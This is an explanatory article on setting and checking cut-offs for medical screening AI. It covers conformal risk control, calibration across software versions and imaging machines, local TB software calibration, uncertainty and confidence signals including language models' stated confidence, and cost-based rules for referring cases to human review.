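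The added 1 stands for the next patient. Suppose the cut-off is the fourth-lowest of the 80 scores, so that three people fall below it. The next diseased patient brings the total to 81. If all 81 come from the same population, the new patient's score is equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest. The software misses this patient only if the score is among the lowest four, and the chance of that is 4 in 81.

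Without the correction, a developer would accept four misses, because 4 of 80 is exactly 5%. The next patient would have a 6.2% chance of being missed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the miss rate in a limited sample fluctuates around the true rate, so an observed rate at the limit does not ensure that the true rate meets it.

The proof also requires that a more cautious setting never adds errors. Missed disease meets this condition, since lowering the cut-off can't create a miss. Other measures may not, such as the error rate among the cases an AI doesn't refer, which can go up or down as the confidence threshold rises. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the guarantee can fail badly when this condition isn't met.

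### What "on average" allows

The 5% limit holds on average over all the calibration sets a programme might have drawn. A real programme draws only one, and its cut-off then has a fixed true miss rate that may be above or below 5%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the distribution of the true sensitivity across calibration sets. With 80 cases and a 5% limit, it is Beta(77, 4), which has a mean of 95.1%. The true miss rate has a 43% chance of exceeding 5% and an 11% chance of exceeding 8%.

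The same tutorial recommends about 1,000 calibration cases for most purposes. With that many cases and an error limit of 10%, the true error rate usually falls between 8% and 12%. If the error being limited is missed disease, all 1,000 cases must be people who have the disease, and the invented programme would take more than twelve years to find them.

*RetinaGuard* (2026), which describes a system that sorts retinal photographs, shows the same spread in practice. In one split of the data into calibration and test sets, the rate of unsafe automatic decisions was 5.5%, against a limit of 5%. Over many random splits the rate averaged 4.9%, as the theory predicts, but in one split out of ten it was about 6.9% or higher.

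A programme can require a stronger guarantee that the true miss rate is below the limit with, say, 95% probability. By the same formula as before, the smallest calibration set then needs 59 diseased people for a 5% limit and 299 for a 1% limit. With 80 diseased people and a 5% limit, the cut-off may miss none of them, compared with three under the average rule. It must therefore be at or below the lowest score of any diseased person in the set, so one unusual case can lower it enough to flag a great many healthy people. The stronger guarantee is still better for a rule that decides whether a patient gets any further examination, because each site uses a single cut-off, whose miss rate may be higher than the average across many possible cut-offs.

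A method can also meet an average error limit and still be wrong much more often for one group of patients. In the tutorial's example, a method that is always right for 90% of people and always wrong for the other 10% meets a 10% error limit.

*When accuracy hides risk* (Xiang, Yu and Xu, 2026) reports a milder case in surgery. Its AI analyses video of gallbladder removals to confirm that the surgeon has exposed the anatomy properly before placing the first clip. A wrong confirmation could contribute to a bile duct injury. The researchers set the threshold so that wrong confirmations would average 10%, and tested it on 300 videos. In 39 videos, one of the three expert panel members accepted the view but the panel rejected it. The AI wrongly confirmed eight of these (21%).

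Xiang and colleagues then used a stricter rule that limited errors with high probability, both overall and within this disputed group. Under this rule, the AI wrongly confirmed two of the 39 videos, but with so few videos the true error rate could still be as high as 15%. The AI also gave timely confirmation in only 10% of the operations where the view was good, down from 35%. A programme has to choose which groups it wants to protect before it collects the data, because each group needs its own minimum number of calibration cases.

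All these guarantees assume that future patients and their images resemble those in the calibration set. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe a correction that gives more weight to calibration cases that look like the new patients. It works if the mix of patients has changed but the link between image and disease has not. For other changes, they prove only that the limit loosens as the difference grows. A new scanner or software version can shift every patient's score, and the old calibration set is little help in estimating by how much.

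### Why a cut-off does not travel

A published sensitivity applies to a model at a particular cut-off. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2025), in *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening*, ran one version of Lunit's mammography AI on 1,200 breasts, 318 of them with cancer. At the developer's recommended cut-off of 10, sensitivity was 88.7% and specificity 87.4%. At 4.5, which they chose to match the specificity of human readers, sensitivity was 92.1% and specificity about 79%. The lower cut-off found 11 more cancers, but at the invented programme's prevalence it would add roughly 300 false alarms for each extra case found. Both sensitivities are accurate, but neither alone is a reason to prefer the product.

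A software update can also change sensitivity at a fixed cut-off, as in the earlier CAD4TB example. Fehr, Gunda and colleagues (2023), in *CAD4TB software updates*, ran three versions of the program on the same chest X-rays from 9,912 people in rural South Africa.

| Version | Median score | Sensitivity at a cut-off of 40 | People flagged at 40 | Cut-off that matches a radiologist's sensitivity |
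|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28 | 79.8% | 27.0% | 40 |
| 6 | 35 | 88.9% | 45.9% | 47 |
| 7 | 11 | 66.7% | 10.3% | 20 |

The three versions separated sick from healthy people about equally well, but their scores were scaled differently. At a cut-off of 40, version 6 missed 11 of the 99 people with confirmed tuberculosis and version 7 missed 33. The sensitivities may be too high, because most people with no symptoms and a normal-looking X-ray had no sputum test, but the versions were compared on the same people.

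*Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes* (Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in data from South Africa and Lesotho, version 6 of CAD4TB needed a cut-off of 52 to reach 90% sensitivity, while version 7 needed a cut-off of 21. Not every update moves the scale this far. *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays* reports that versions 2 and 3 of a rival program, qXR, had similar sensitivity at the same cut-offs, although version 3 was more accurate overall. Buyers can't tell in advance how far an update will move the scale because manufacturers treat the changes between versions as trade secrets, as Fehr and colleagues complain.

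The machine that takes the image matters too. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran one commercial AI on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme that used machines from three makers. They first chose a cut-off of 23 for all the machines, then a separate one for each.

| Machine | Cancers | Median score | Sensitivity at 23 | Separate cut-off | Sensitivity at the separate cut-off |
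|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 74 | 10 | 90.5% | 37 | 87.8% |
| GE | 21 | 8 | 90.5% | 30 | 90.5% |
| Philips | 35 | 3 | 65.7% | 16 | 77.1% |

Sensitivity across all machines was 83.8% at a cut-off of 23, and a programme that checked only this total would not have noticed that the AI was missing a third of the cancers on the Philips machine. Radiologists found 94% of the cancers on that machine, so its images were good enough for people to read. The manufacturer says most of the AI's training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, and Blum and colleagues suspect this is the cause.

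A separate cut-off recovered only four of the twelve cancers that the AI had missed on the Philips machine. Changing the cut-off can correct for a shift in the AI's scores, but it can't restore the AI's ability to tell cancers from healthy tissue. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using the AI on such a machine. Their results for the separate cut-offs are less certain than their finding that the AI failed, because they chose the cut-offs with the Youden index and tested them on the same mammograms. They had too few cancers to set some aside for a separate test.

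Tuberculosis software shows a similar pattern across X-ray machines. Nzimande and colleagues found that the cut-off CAD4TB version 7 needed to reach 90% sensitivity ranged from 7 to 39 across five machines. Part of this range is probably noise, because the 39 came from a machine with only 17 tuberculosis cases and so depended on one or two patients. The machines also served different groups of patients, which could also have affected the cut-offs.

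Ciurescu and colleagues report that such shifts changed the recall rate in a regional breast-screening programme in the UK. The AI recalled 48.3% of women for further tests with the vendor's cut-off and 13.0% after local calibration. The rate then roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines, and the programme needed a separate cut-off for each software version.

### Calibrating at the site

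For these reasons, WHO advises programmes to calibrate tuberculosis software locally. The Stop TB Partnership describes four strategies, which differ mainly in how much a programme learns about the people the software clears.

| Strategy | What the programme does | Data it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set and forget | Takes a cut-off from the manufacturer, a published study or earlier experience and keeps it | None of its own | Assumes that local patients and machines match the source |
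| Reactive adjustment | Moves the cut-off in small steps when problems appear, such as many missed cases | Scores and sputum results from routine work | Has no set statistical method |
| Iterative calibration | Sets a numerical goal and analyses the data in rounds until the cut-off reaches it | Scores and sputum results, for everyone or only for people above the cut-off | Needs a skilled analyst |
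| Full calibration study | Gives a local sample the sputum test whatever their score, then chooses the cut-off | Sputum results for everyone in the sample | Needs a skilled analyst and, where the disease is rare, a very large sample |

The full study is the only one of the four that always measures sensitivity. Iterative calibration can measure it if it includes sputum results from people below the cut-off. If it includes only people above the cut-off, it can be used to control the number of tests or the share that come back positive, but not to count the missed cases.

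The full study is also the most expensive. Stop TB Partnership calculates that a programme needs 138 people with tuberculosis to measure a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points. It would have to test 27,600 people to find them where 0.5% have the disease, and 69,000 where 0.2% do. A case-control study needs only 276 people from existing records, 138 known cases and 138 people without the disease. This is the realistic choice for most small programmes. However, clinic records over-represent people who were ill enough to seek care, so the cases must come from the kind of screening in which the programme will use the software.

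Some manufacturers offer a smaller service. For example, programmes that buy CAD4TB through one international supply scheme get a single calibration on up to 200 local X-rays, half of them from people with tuberculosis. If the software finds 90 of 100 cases, the lower bound on its sensitivity is about 84%. A test of this size can reveal a badly wrong cut-off, but that result would not show that the software meets a 90% target.

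*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes how a programme without the means for a full study chose its cut-off. Médecins Sans Frontières was screening people from a mobile X-ray truck in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila, and introduced CAD4TB version 7 in late 2022. Radiologists had previously sent 35% of people for a sputum test. The team ran the software on 641 of the earlier X-rays and found that a cut-off of 27 would send the same share. They started at 25 to be cautious.

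The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from the software's referrals, and the truck screened up to 87 people a day, so laboratory capacity limited the software to flagging about 35% of them. In the first two weeks it flagged 37.5%, so the team raised the cut-off to 28. Eight months later they looked at the people who had scored from 28 to 31, found that only 1.5% of their sputum tests were positive, and raised the cut-off to 32. By their estimate, this avoided 402 of 2,218 tests and missed seven of 340 known cases, or 2%.

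Using the manufacturer's recommended cut-off of 60 without checking it against local data would have been much worse, missing 88 of the 340 cases (26%). The local data were clearly good enough to reject that cut-off.

The team's data could not establish the sensitivity of the cut-off it chose. People who scored below the cut-off had a sputum test only if they reported symptoms, and the 340 cases all came from people who had scored at least 28. The count therefore misses anyone with tuberculosis who had a lower score and no symptoms. After the change to 32, the share of screened people with confirmed tuberculosis fell from 4.9% to 4.2%, a relative drop of about 14%, although the team had expected to lose 2%. Chance or a change in who came to the truck could explain the difference. To find out, the team would have needed to test some people without symptoms who scored below the cut-off, but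 the laboratory had little spare capacity.

A site that calibrates its own cut-off has repeated only the developer's first step. It still needs a locked test, so it should check the cut-off on later patients before relying on it. Sites also need a way to repeat this work with little effort after each update. Ciurescu and colleagues propose that a screening programme keep a fixed set of its own past examinations with confirmed outcomes and run every new version on it before use. This would have quickly exposed the shift between CAD4TB versions 6 and 7. A site can't use the set to detect a shift caused by a new X-ray machine, because all the stored images come from the old one.

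## How can a system tell that it is unsure of a case?

A system whose cut-off meets its target on average still gives some patients the wrong answer. To refer those patients to a person, the system needs a confidence signal, a number that it can calculate without the right answer and that tends to be lower when its answer is wrong. Developers derive this signal from the model's probabilities, from disagreement between several models or several runs, or from a comparison of the new image with the training images.

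### Ambiguous cases and unfamiliar cases

Some cases are ambiguous. A faint shadow on a chest X-ray may be an early tumour or an old scar, and two good radiologists may disagree. More training data would help little, because the image doesn't contain enough information to tell the two apart. Machine-learning researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty. Other cases are unfamiliar, such as a child's X-ray when all the training images came from adults. This is epistemic uncertainty, and the right training data would reduce it.

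Ambiguous images and unfamiliar images call for different responses. A radiologist may do no better than the AI on an ambiguous image, and the patient may need another kind of test. *Confidence is Not Reliability*, a 2026 paper on brain tumour images, cites earlier evidence that model uncertainty rises with disagreement between human readers, so referring uncertain cases may work no better than referring cases at random when the images are truly ambiguous. An image that is unfamiliar to the AI may be easy for a radiologist, and a run of such images suggests that a scanner or the mix of patients has changed.

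### The model's own probabilities

The simplest signal is the distance between the score and the cut-off. Strong, Men and Noble (2024), in *Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare*, used it for a language model that looks for spinal disorders in MRI reports. If p is the probability of the disorder and the cut-off is 0.5, then

confidence = 2 × |p − 0.5|.

This is 0 at the cut-off and 1 when p is 0 or 1. A programme with a different cut-off has to measure the distance from its own cut-off. In the earlier example with a cut-off of 0.10, a score of 0.12 is only 0.02 away, so the case goes to a doctor.

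Entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over K possible answers. In the version that *IMPACT-Seg* (2026) uses for software that outlines organs,

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_K log p_K) / log K.

The normalized entropy H is 0 when one answer has all the probability and 1 when all answers are equally probable. With two possible answers, entropy ranks cases by uncertainty in the same order as the distance of the probability from 0.5. With more than two, it also reflects how the remaining probability is divided among the other answers. For example, if the leading one of three possible diagnoses has 50%, H is 0.63 when one rival has the other 50% and 0.95 when two rivals have 25% each.

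Both measures are good at finding ambiguous cases but less good at finding unfamiliar ones. The model has to divide 100% among the answers it was built to give, so a chest X-ray model will return a probability of tuberculosis for a picture of a knee. Unfamiliar images tend to get a lower top probability, as *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes, but some get a high one.

Software that outlines lesions usually averages its uncertainty over the region it has outlined, so a lesion that it misses entirely gets no uncertainty score. *IMPACT-Seg* counts these misses as undetectable failures.

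### Disagreement between models and between runs

To build a deep ensemble, developers train the same network several times from different random starting points. The resulting networks tend to agree on a case unless the training data left the answer open. *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, uses their disagreement as the signal of uncertainty.

Monte Carlo dropout needs less computing power because it uses only one network. Dropout means switching off random parts of a network during training. Developers leave it on when the system is in use, run the same image through perhaps ten times, and measure how much the answers vary. In a related method, test-time augmentation, they instead rotate or brighten the image slightly and check whether the answer changes. This mainly reveals ambiguity in the image.

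An ensemble can also separate the two kinds of doubt. The entropy of the average answer measures total doubt. Subtracting the average entropy of the individual answers leaves the part due to disagreement between the models, called mutual information. The table shows three invented cases with four models each.

| Case | Probability of disease from each model | Total doubt | Average doubt within each model | Disagreement |
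|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| Confident | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average probability is 0.50 in the first two cases, so distance from the cut-off does not distinguish them. In the third case, the table would look the same whether the models were all right or all wrong.

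These methods differ in running time and in the size of the uncertainty values they produce. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), an ensemble of five networks took about four times as long to run as one network with dropout, but dropout tended to mark large areas as slightly uncertain instead of pinpointing errors. In *Towards Trustworthy Breast Tumor Segmentation in Ultrasound using Monte Carlo Dropout* (2025), combining dropout with an ensemble gave an average disagreement several times higher than dropout alone. A confidence threshold chosen for one method therefore can't be reused for another.

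### Sets of possible answers

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of a number. Like conformal risk control, described earlier, it uses calibration cases with known diagnoses. It guarantees that the set of answers contains the right one in, say, 95% of cases. For a yes-or-no question, the set is usually "disease", "no disease" or both, and a simple rule is to refer every case whose set doesn't contain exactly one answer.

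The 95% applies to all cases together, so single answers can be wrong more than 5% of the time. Suppose 60% of cases get a single answer and 40% get both. A set with both answers always includes the right one, so all the errors fall among the single answers, and 5 in 60 of those are wrong, or 8.3%. When a disease is rare, a method could miss everyone who has it and stay within the 5%, so guarding against misses again requires calibrating on people with the disease.

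### Unfamiliar inputs and poor images

Some systems test whether an image resembles the training data, often by measuring how far its internal representation lies from those of the training images. Others rely on an uncertainty measure that should rise when an image is unfamiliar. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) tested whether such measures could identify patients with stents in their blood vessels when the model had not seen stents before. Most methods did about equally well. One did badly when the researchers averaged its uncertainty over the image and much better when they took the highest value, perhaps because a stent takes up little of the image.

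A detector of unfamiliar images doesn't check the diagnosis, so it can flag an unusual image that the model reads correctly and miss an ordinary one that the model gets wrong.

Image quality needs a separate check, such as the one that made IDx-DR return "insufficient quality". Blur can hide a small lesion and make the retina look healthy, so the diagnostic model may return a confident negative.

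### What a probability of 90% is worth

A confidence threshold of 0.90 suggests that about nine in ten answers at that level are right, but this holds only if the model is calibrated. The table uses the 10,000 people in the screening programme to show an invented model whose high confidence scores far exceed its accuracy.

| Average stated probability | People | With the disease | Observed frequency | Gap (percentage points) |
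|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8,932 | 4 | 0.04% | 0.2 |
| 5% | 868 | 21 | 2.4% | 2.6 |
| 50% | 150 | 30 | 20% | 30 |
| 90% | 50 | 25 | 50% | 40 |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which averages the gaps and weights each group by its size:

ECE = sum over groups of (people in group / all people) × gap.

Here the ECE is 1 percentage point, which looks excellent. It is this low because nearly nine in ten people are in the first group, where almost nobody has the disease and the gap is tiny. But for the 200 people with the highest scores, the model is off by 30 or 40 percentage points.

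Strong and colleagues met this problem in their spinal reports, where about 95% of the labels were negative. Their imbalance-adjusted version changes each group's weight to

(1 − γ) × (people in group / all people) + γ / (number of groups),

where γ sets how far the weights move towards treating all groups equally. They used γ = 0.3, which would raise the error in the table from 1 point to about 6. For their own best-calibrated model, the error rose from 0.01 to 0.08. The adjusted figure depends on γ and on the choice of groups, so it is most useful for comparing models on the same data. A hospital learns more from the table itself.

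Temperature scaling is a common repair. The developer divides the model's raw score z by a constant T before converting it into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

Temperature scaling divides a model's score, z, by a constant, T, before converting it to a probability. With T = 2, a score of z = 4 gives 88% instead of 98%, and z = 1 gives 62% instead of 73%. The developer chooses the T that best fits a set of cases with known diagnoses, which makes the percentage used as a threshold more accurate. When there are two possible answers, scaling keeps the cases in the same order of confidence, so it can't move a wrong answer below a right one. A programme that refers the least confident 20% will refer the same people before and after scaling.

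Good calibration is not enough to decide whom to refer either. A model that gave everyone in the invented programme a 0.8% probability would be perfectly calibrated but would give no reason to refer one person before another.

### Checking a closed product from outside

Most of these methods need access to the model, but a hospital that buys AI often gets only a yes or a no. Some manufacturers are adding more information to the output. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm* describes a Siemens Healthineers prototype that detects bleeding in the brain and returns a confidence score, which an earlier version lacked.

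*Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) describes the Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM), a check built at Stanford that works without the manufacturer's help. The researchers trained five networks of different designs to find brain bleeds, using 18,370 public CT scans. Each new scan goes to the commercial product and all five networks, and the number of networks that agree with the product sets the level of confidence.

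| Product's answer | Increased confidence | Similar confidence | Decreased confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | All 5 agree | 3 or 4 agree | 0, 1 or 2 agree |
| No bleed | All 5 agree | 1 to 4 agree | None agrees |

The radiologist disregards the AI's answer for scans in the decreased group and reads them as usual. The rule is stricter for negatives, which enter this group only if none of the networks agrees with the product.

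Fang and colleagues tested EMM with an FDA-cleared product on 2,919 scans from their own institution, 1,315 of which showed a bleed.

| Product's result | All 5 networks agree | At least 1 disagrees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed found correctly | 632 | 151 | 783 |
| No bleed, correct | 847 | 697 | 1,544 |
| Bleed missed | 117 | 415 | 532 |
| False alarm | 21 | 39 | 60 |

Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* says EMM failed to detect an error in only 4% of cases. In those 138 scans, the product was wrong and all five networks agreed with it. They are 4% of all scans but 23% of the product's 592 errors. Most were missed bleeds that were very small or easily confused with something else. Larger bleeds produced more agreement, so EMM gives the most reassurance on cases that people also find easiest.

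The researchers then estimated the benefit of rereading every scan in the decreased group, assuming the radiologist is always right. They compared the relative gain in accuracy with the rate of false alarms, meaning rereads of scans the product had read correctly.

| Scans with a bleed | Product says bleed: gain | False alarms | Product says no bleed: gain | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
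| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

The 38% is large partly because the starting point is low. When only 5% of scans show a bleed, fewer than half of the product's positive results are correct.

For negatives, Fang and colleagues conclude that the gain outweighs the false alarms only when 30% of scans show a bleed. This conclusion treats a missed bleed and a needless reread as about equally bad. At 5%, their figures imply roughly four needless rereads for each missed bleed found, which many hospitals would accept. A bigger weakness is that the decreased group contains only about one in five of the missed bleeds. The product found 60% of the bleeds in this sample, and rereading that group would raise the figure to about 67%. A looser rule for negatives would catch more bleeds but also send more normal scans back to the radiologist.

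EMM also depends on the five networks making different mistakes from the product. The networks were all trained on the same public scans, and Fang and colleagues don't know whether the manufacturer used those scans too. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief, reports that EMM's performance varied by gender, age and race. Each new use needs its own labelled scans, although the benefit of adding more levelled off after about 10,000.

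### Language models

A language model can include a confidence score with its diagnosis. This requires nothing extra and works with closed products, but the score is text that the model generates and may have little to do with how often the model is right.

In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. GPT-5 got 83% right, and its average stated confidence was 81%. The older GPT-4o got 78% right, with an average stated confidence of 91%. Warning the models that details might be missing barely changed their confidence. The researchers then replaced the right answer with "insufficient information". GPT-5 chose that option only 19% of the time and GPT-4o 38%. GPT-5 was therefore well calibrated on ordinary questions but usually chose a wrong answer when no diagnosis on the list was correct. Newer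 models have since replaced both, and real cases are less clear-cut than exam questions.

Stated confidence did worse on images. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether eight open-weight models could tell if single slices of brain MRI showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. On slices from patients treated for brain tumours, no confidence threshold, even one chosen after seeing the results, kept the error rate among accepted answers to 5% for any model. With a 10% limit, one model's answers could be accepted for 24% of the slices, and the other models' for at most 2.5%. The confidence stated by the best model, Gemma-4-12B, depended on which answer it gave, not on whether the answer was right. It averaged 97% both when the model correctly reported a tumour and when it wrongly reported one.

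The test was hard because a radiologist would see the whole scan, and because the reference counted scars and radiation changes as abnormal. On scans of healthy volunteers, InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% target without referring anyone, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B met a 20% target. But InternVL2.5-8B missed 58% of the patients' abnormal slices, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 96%. A hospital that validated its threshold on mostly healthy people could easily choose one of these models.

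Agreement between repeated answers is a more reliable sign of confidence than the probability a model gives to its words. Qiu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents*, had a small model work up 551 emergency cases by asking for the history, tests and scans. They then ranked the cases by confidence and kept the top half. The diagnosis was right in 89.8% of the kept cases when they ranked by the probability the model had given to the words of its diagnosis, and in 98.9% when they ranked by agreement between five complete work-ups. The model's stated confidence was hard to use because more than 60% of cases had a value of either 0.95 or 1.0, and no threshold could separate cases with the same value.

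Five work-ups take five times as much computation as one, so Qiu and colleagues tried a signal that needs only one per case. They hid the diagnosis and the reasoning from the model and had it rate, on a five-step scale, whether the evidence collected was enough to support a diagnosis. This also reached 98.9%. Neither signal was safe for every group of cases. When scans were missing or the disease was atypical, repeated runs could reach the same wrong diagnosis, and the researchers' protocol sent every such case to a clinician.

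Other methods use the numbers inside the network as it processes the question. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained a simple classifier on those numbers to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of entropy or repeated answers. This area fell by 0.12 and 0.21 on two other sets of exam questions, so a hospital would need to retrain or at least retest the classifier on its own cases.

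Strong and colleagues found a similar advantage in their spinal reports. The probability given in their tuned model's written answers had a calibration error of 0.27, compared with 0.01 for one calculated from its internal state. Their system also gives the reviewer the main reason for and against the disorder in each referred case, an approach they call guided deferral. In a pilot with 20 biomedical researchers and the 30 least certain cases, every participant became more accurate after seeing these reasons. None was a spinal specialist, so the gain may be smaller for a radiologist.

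### Confident errors

Every signal described here gives high confidence to some wrong answers, and a confidence threshold can't refer those cases to manual review. The table shows how often this happened. The last system, Decision2Care, gives a probability for each diagnosis after a single work-up. Bao, Wu and colleagues tested it on 546 emergency admissions in *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026).

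| System | What counts as confident | Share of cases | All errors | Confident errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, exam questions | States at least 80% | Not reported | 108 | 90 (83%) |
| Brain-bleed product with EMM | All 5 networks agree | 55% | 592 | 138 (23%) |
| GPT-5, exam questions | States at least 80% | Not reported | 86 | 17 (20%) |
| Small model with evidence rating | Top half of cases | 50% | 88 | 3 (3%) |
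| Decision2Care | Probability of at least 0.70 | 49% | 71 | 4 (6%) |

An uninformative signal would leave about half of the errors among the most confident half of the cases, so the two emergency systems did very well. But they had an easier task than a screening programme. Nearly half of the cases that Decision2Care kept were appendicitis, and it got all 130 right. Both sets of results also come from the records of one American hospital.

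Bao and colleagues traced each of the four confident errors to one imaging report. Decision2Care's confidence in its diagnosis was between 0.23 and 0.47 before the report and between 0.72 and 0.85 after it. When they removed the report, the diagnosis was right in three of the four cases. The confidence measure had risen with the evidence, as designed, but the evidence supported the wrong diagnosis.

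To reach such cases by raising the threshold, a system must first send every less confident case to manual review, including the many correct ones. EMM can't do this, because it has no level above five out of five. Perfect calibration would not remove confident errors either. In the invented programme, a confidence of 99.96% in the AI's 8,932 negatives would be accurate, but four people with the disease would still go home undiagnosed. If doctors reread 1,000 of those negatives at random, they would on average find fewer than one of the four.

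## Which cases should go to manual review?

A confidence signal ranks cases by uncertainty, but a programme still has to decide how uncertain a case must be before a reader reviews it. That depends on the cost of a review, how serious each kind of error is and how often readers make mistakes themselves. Programmes usually set two cut-offs. The AI clears people who score below the lower cut-off and flags those who score above the upper one, and a reader reviews the cases in between.

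### Two cut-offs from three costs

The rule for setting these cut-offs goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), which treats all errors as equally bad. If a referral is a fraction c as bad as an error, the machine should answer only when its chance of being wrong is below c. For a yes-or-no question, *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) writes this as two cut-offs, c and 1 − c. When c is 0.2, these are the 20% and 80% cut-offs in the earlier tumour example.

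The same reasoning works when a miss costs more than a false alarm. Suppose a review costs 1 unit, a false alarm 10 and a miss 500, and the reviewer is always right. For a person with probability p of disease, the expected costs are

clear: 500 × p

flag: 10 × (1 − p)

refer: 1.

Clearing is cheaper than referring when p is below 1/500, or 0.2%. Flagging is cheaper than referring when 1 − p is below 1/10, so when p is above 90%. In general:

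- clear the case if p < review cost / miss cost
- flag it if p > 1 − (review cost / false-alarm cost)
- refer it otherwise.

The band from 0.2% to 90% is very wide because a review carries a much smaller loss than either error. The band narrows as the loss from a review increases.

| Cost of a review | Clear below | Flag above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 90% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 80% |
| 5 | 1% | 50% |
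| 8 | 1.6% | 20% |
| 9.8 or more | 2% | 2% |

If manual review costs 9.8 units per case, the two cut-offs meet and the AI refers nobody. They meet at 10/510, or about 2%, which is the single cut-off that the earlier threshold formula gives for these costs. Clearing and flagging both cost 9.8 units on average at that point, which is the most the AI's best answer can cost. At 50%, flagging costs only 5 units. Readers with little time should therefore start with the cases near 2%. Sorting the queue by entropy would give them the wrong cases first, because entropy peaks at 50%.

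Some programmes can't say how large an expected loss would justify a review. They can instead fix the highest acceptable loss from errors among the cases the AI keeps, or the smallest share of cases it must keep. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that the best policy is still to refer a case when the expected loss from the AI's answer exceeds a threshold. A fixed budget of reading hours therefore implies a level of expected loss that justifies a review, even if nobody calculates it.

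All of this assumes accurate probabilities. The overconfident model in the previous section gave 50 people an average score of 90%, but only half of them had the disease. Flagging them would cost about 5 units each, compared with 1 for a review. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A programme can also choose both cut-offs directly from the ROC curve by finding the pair with the lowest total cost on real cases. According to *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018), this method has worked better than Chow's rule on real data.

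Suppose a well-calibrated AI sorts the 10,000 people in the invented programme like this:

| Probability of disease | Action | People | With the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2% | Clear | 7,969 | 1 |
| 0.2% to 90% | Refer | 2,000 | 50 |
| Above 90% | Flag | 31 | 29 |

The AI decides 80% of the cases itself, but most of the people with the disease are in the other 20%.

### Cut-offs from predictive values

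Clinicians may find it easier to say how reliable an answer must be than to quantify the harm of a missed cancer. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the required reliability. A hospital chooses a minimum PPV for flagged cases and a minimum NPV for cleared ones. Software then searches the hospital's past cases for the lowest upper cut-off and the highest lower cut-off that meet those minimums. People must read the cases between the two cut-offs, which the paper calls the "Gray Zone". The hospital can also set one predictive value and the largest workload it can handle, and the software calculates the other predictive value.

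A predictive-value target resembles Chow's rule, but it limits the average risk across a whole zone rather than the risk of each case. In the invented programme, the AI clears people whose own risk is below 0.2%, and one of the 7,969 people it clears has the disease. An NPV target of 99.8% uses the same 0.2%, but would let the AI keep clearing people with higher scores until the average risk among those cleared reached 0.2%. By then it would have missed nearly 20 of the 80 people with the disease.

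One of Kim and colleagues' example policies, for high-volume screening, requires an NPV of at least 99%. That is hard to achieve in their data, where 40% of the women had cancer, but the invented programme could do it by clearing everybody, which gives the NPV of 99.2% mentioned earlier. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their zones depend on prevalence. *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices* concludes that predictive values may not be practical for judging AI that clears cancer-screening cases, and recommends weighing costs and benefits instead.

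The framework is more convincing as a way to compare products. Kim and colleagues ran two FDA-cleared mammography AIs on 1,000 mammograms, 400 of them with cancer. The products had areas under the ROC curve of 0.928 and 0.882. When the researchers allowed no missed cancers among the cleared cases, the product with the lower area cleared 290 women and the other cleared 167. With reliability targets below 95%, the product with the higher area left fewer cases for people to read. However, the no-miss cut-off depends on the lowest-scoring cancer, so one unusual tumour could reverse the ranking at that cut-off.

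### How many cases can readers take?

A risk-coverage curve shows what a programme gains by referring more cases. To draw one, developers rank the cases by confidence, keep the most confident 90%, 80%, 70% and so on, and plot the error rate among the cases kept at each level. If the confidence signal is useful, the error rate falls as fewer cases are kept. For example, *ClinNet* (2026), which describes an AI that grades arthritis of the knee, reports that accuracy on the kept cases rose steadily as the system rejected more of the uncertain ones.

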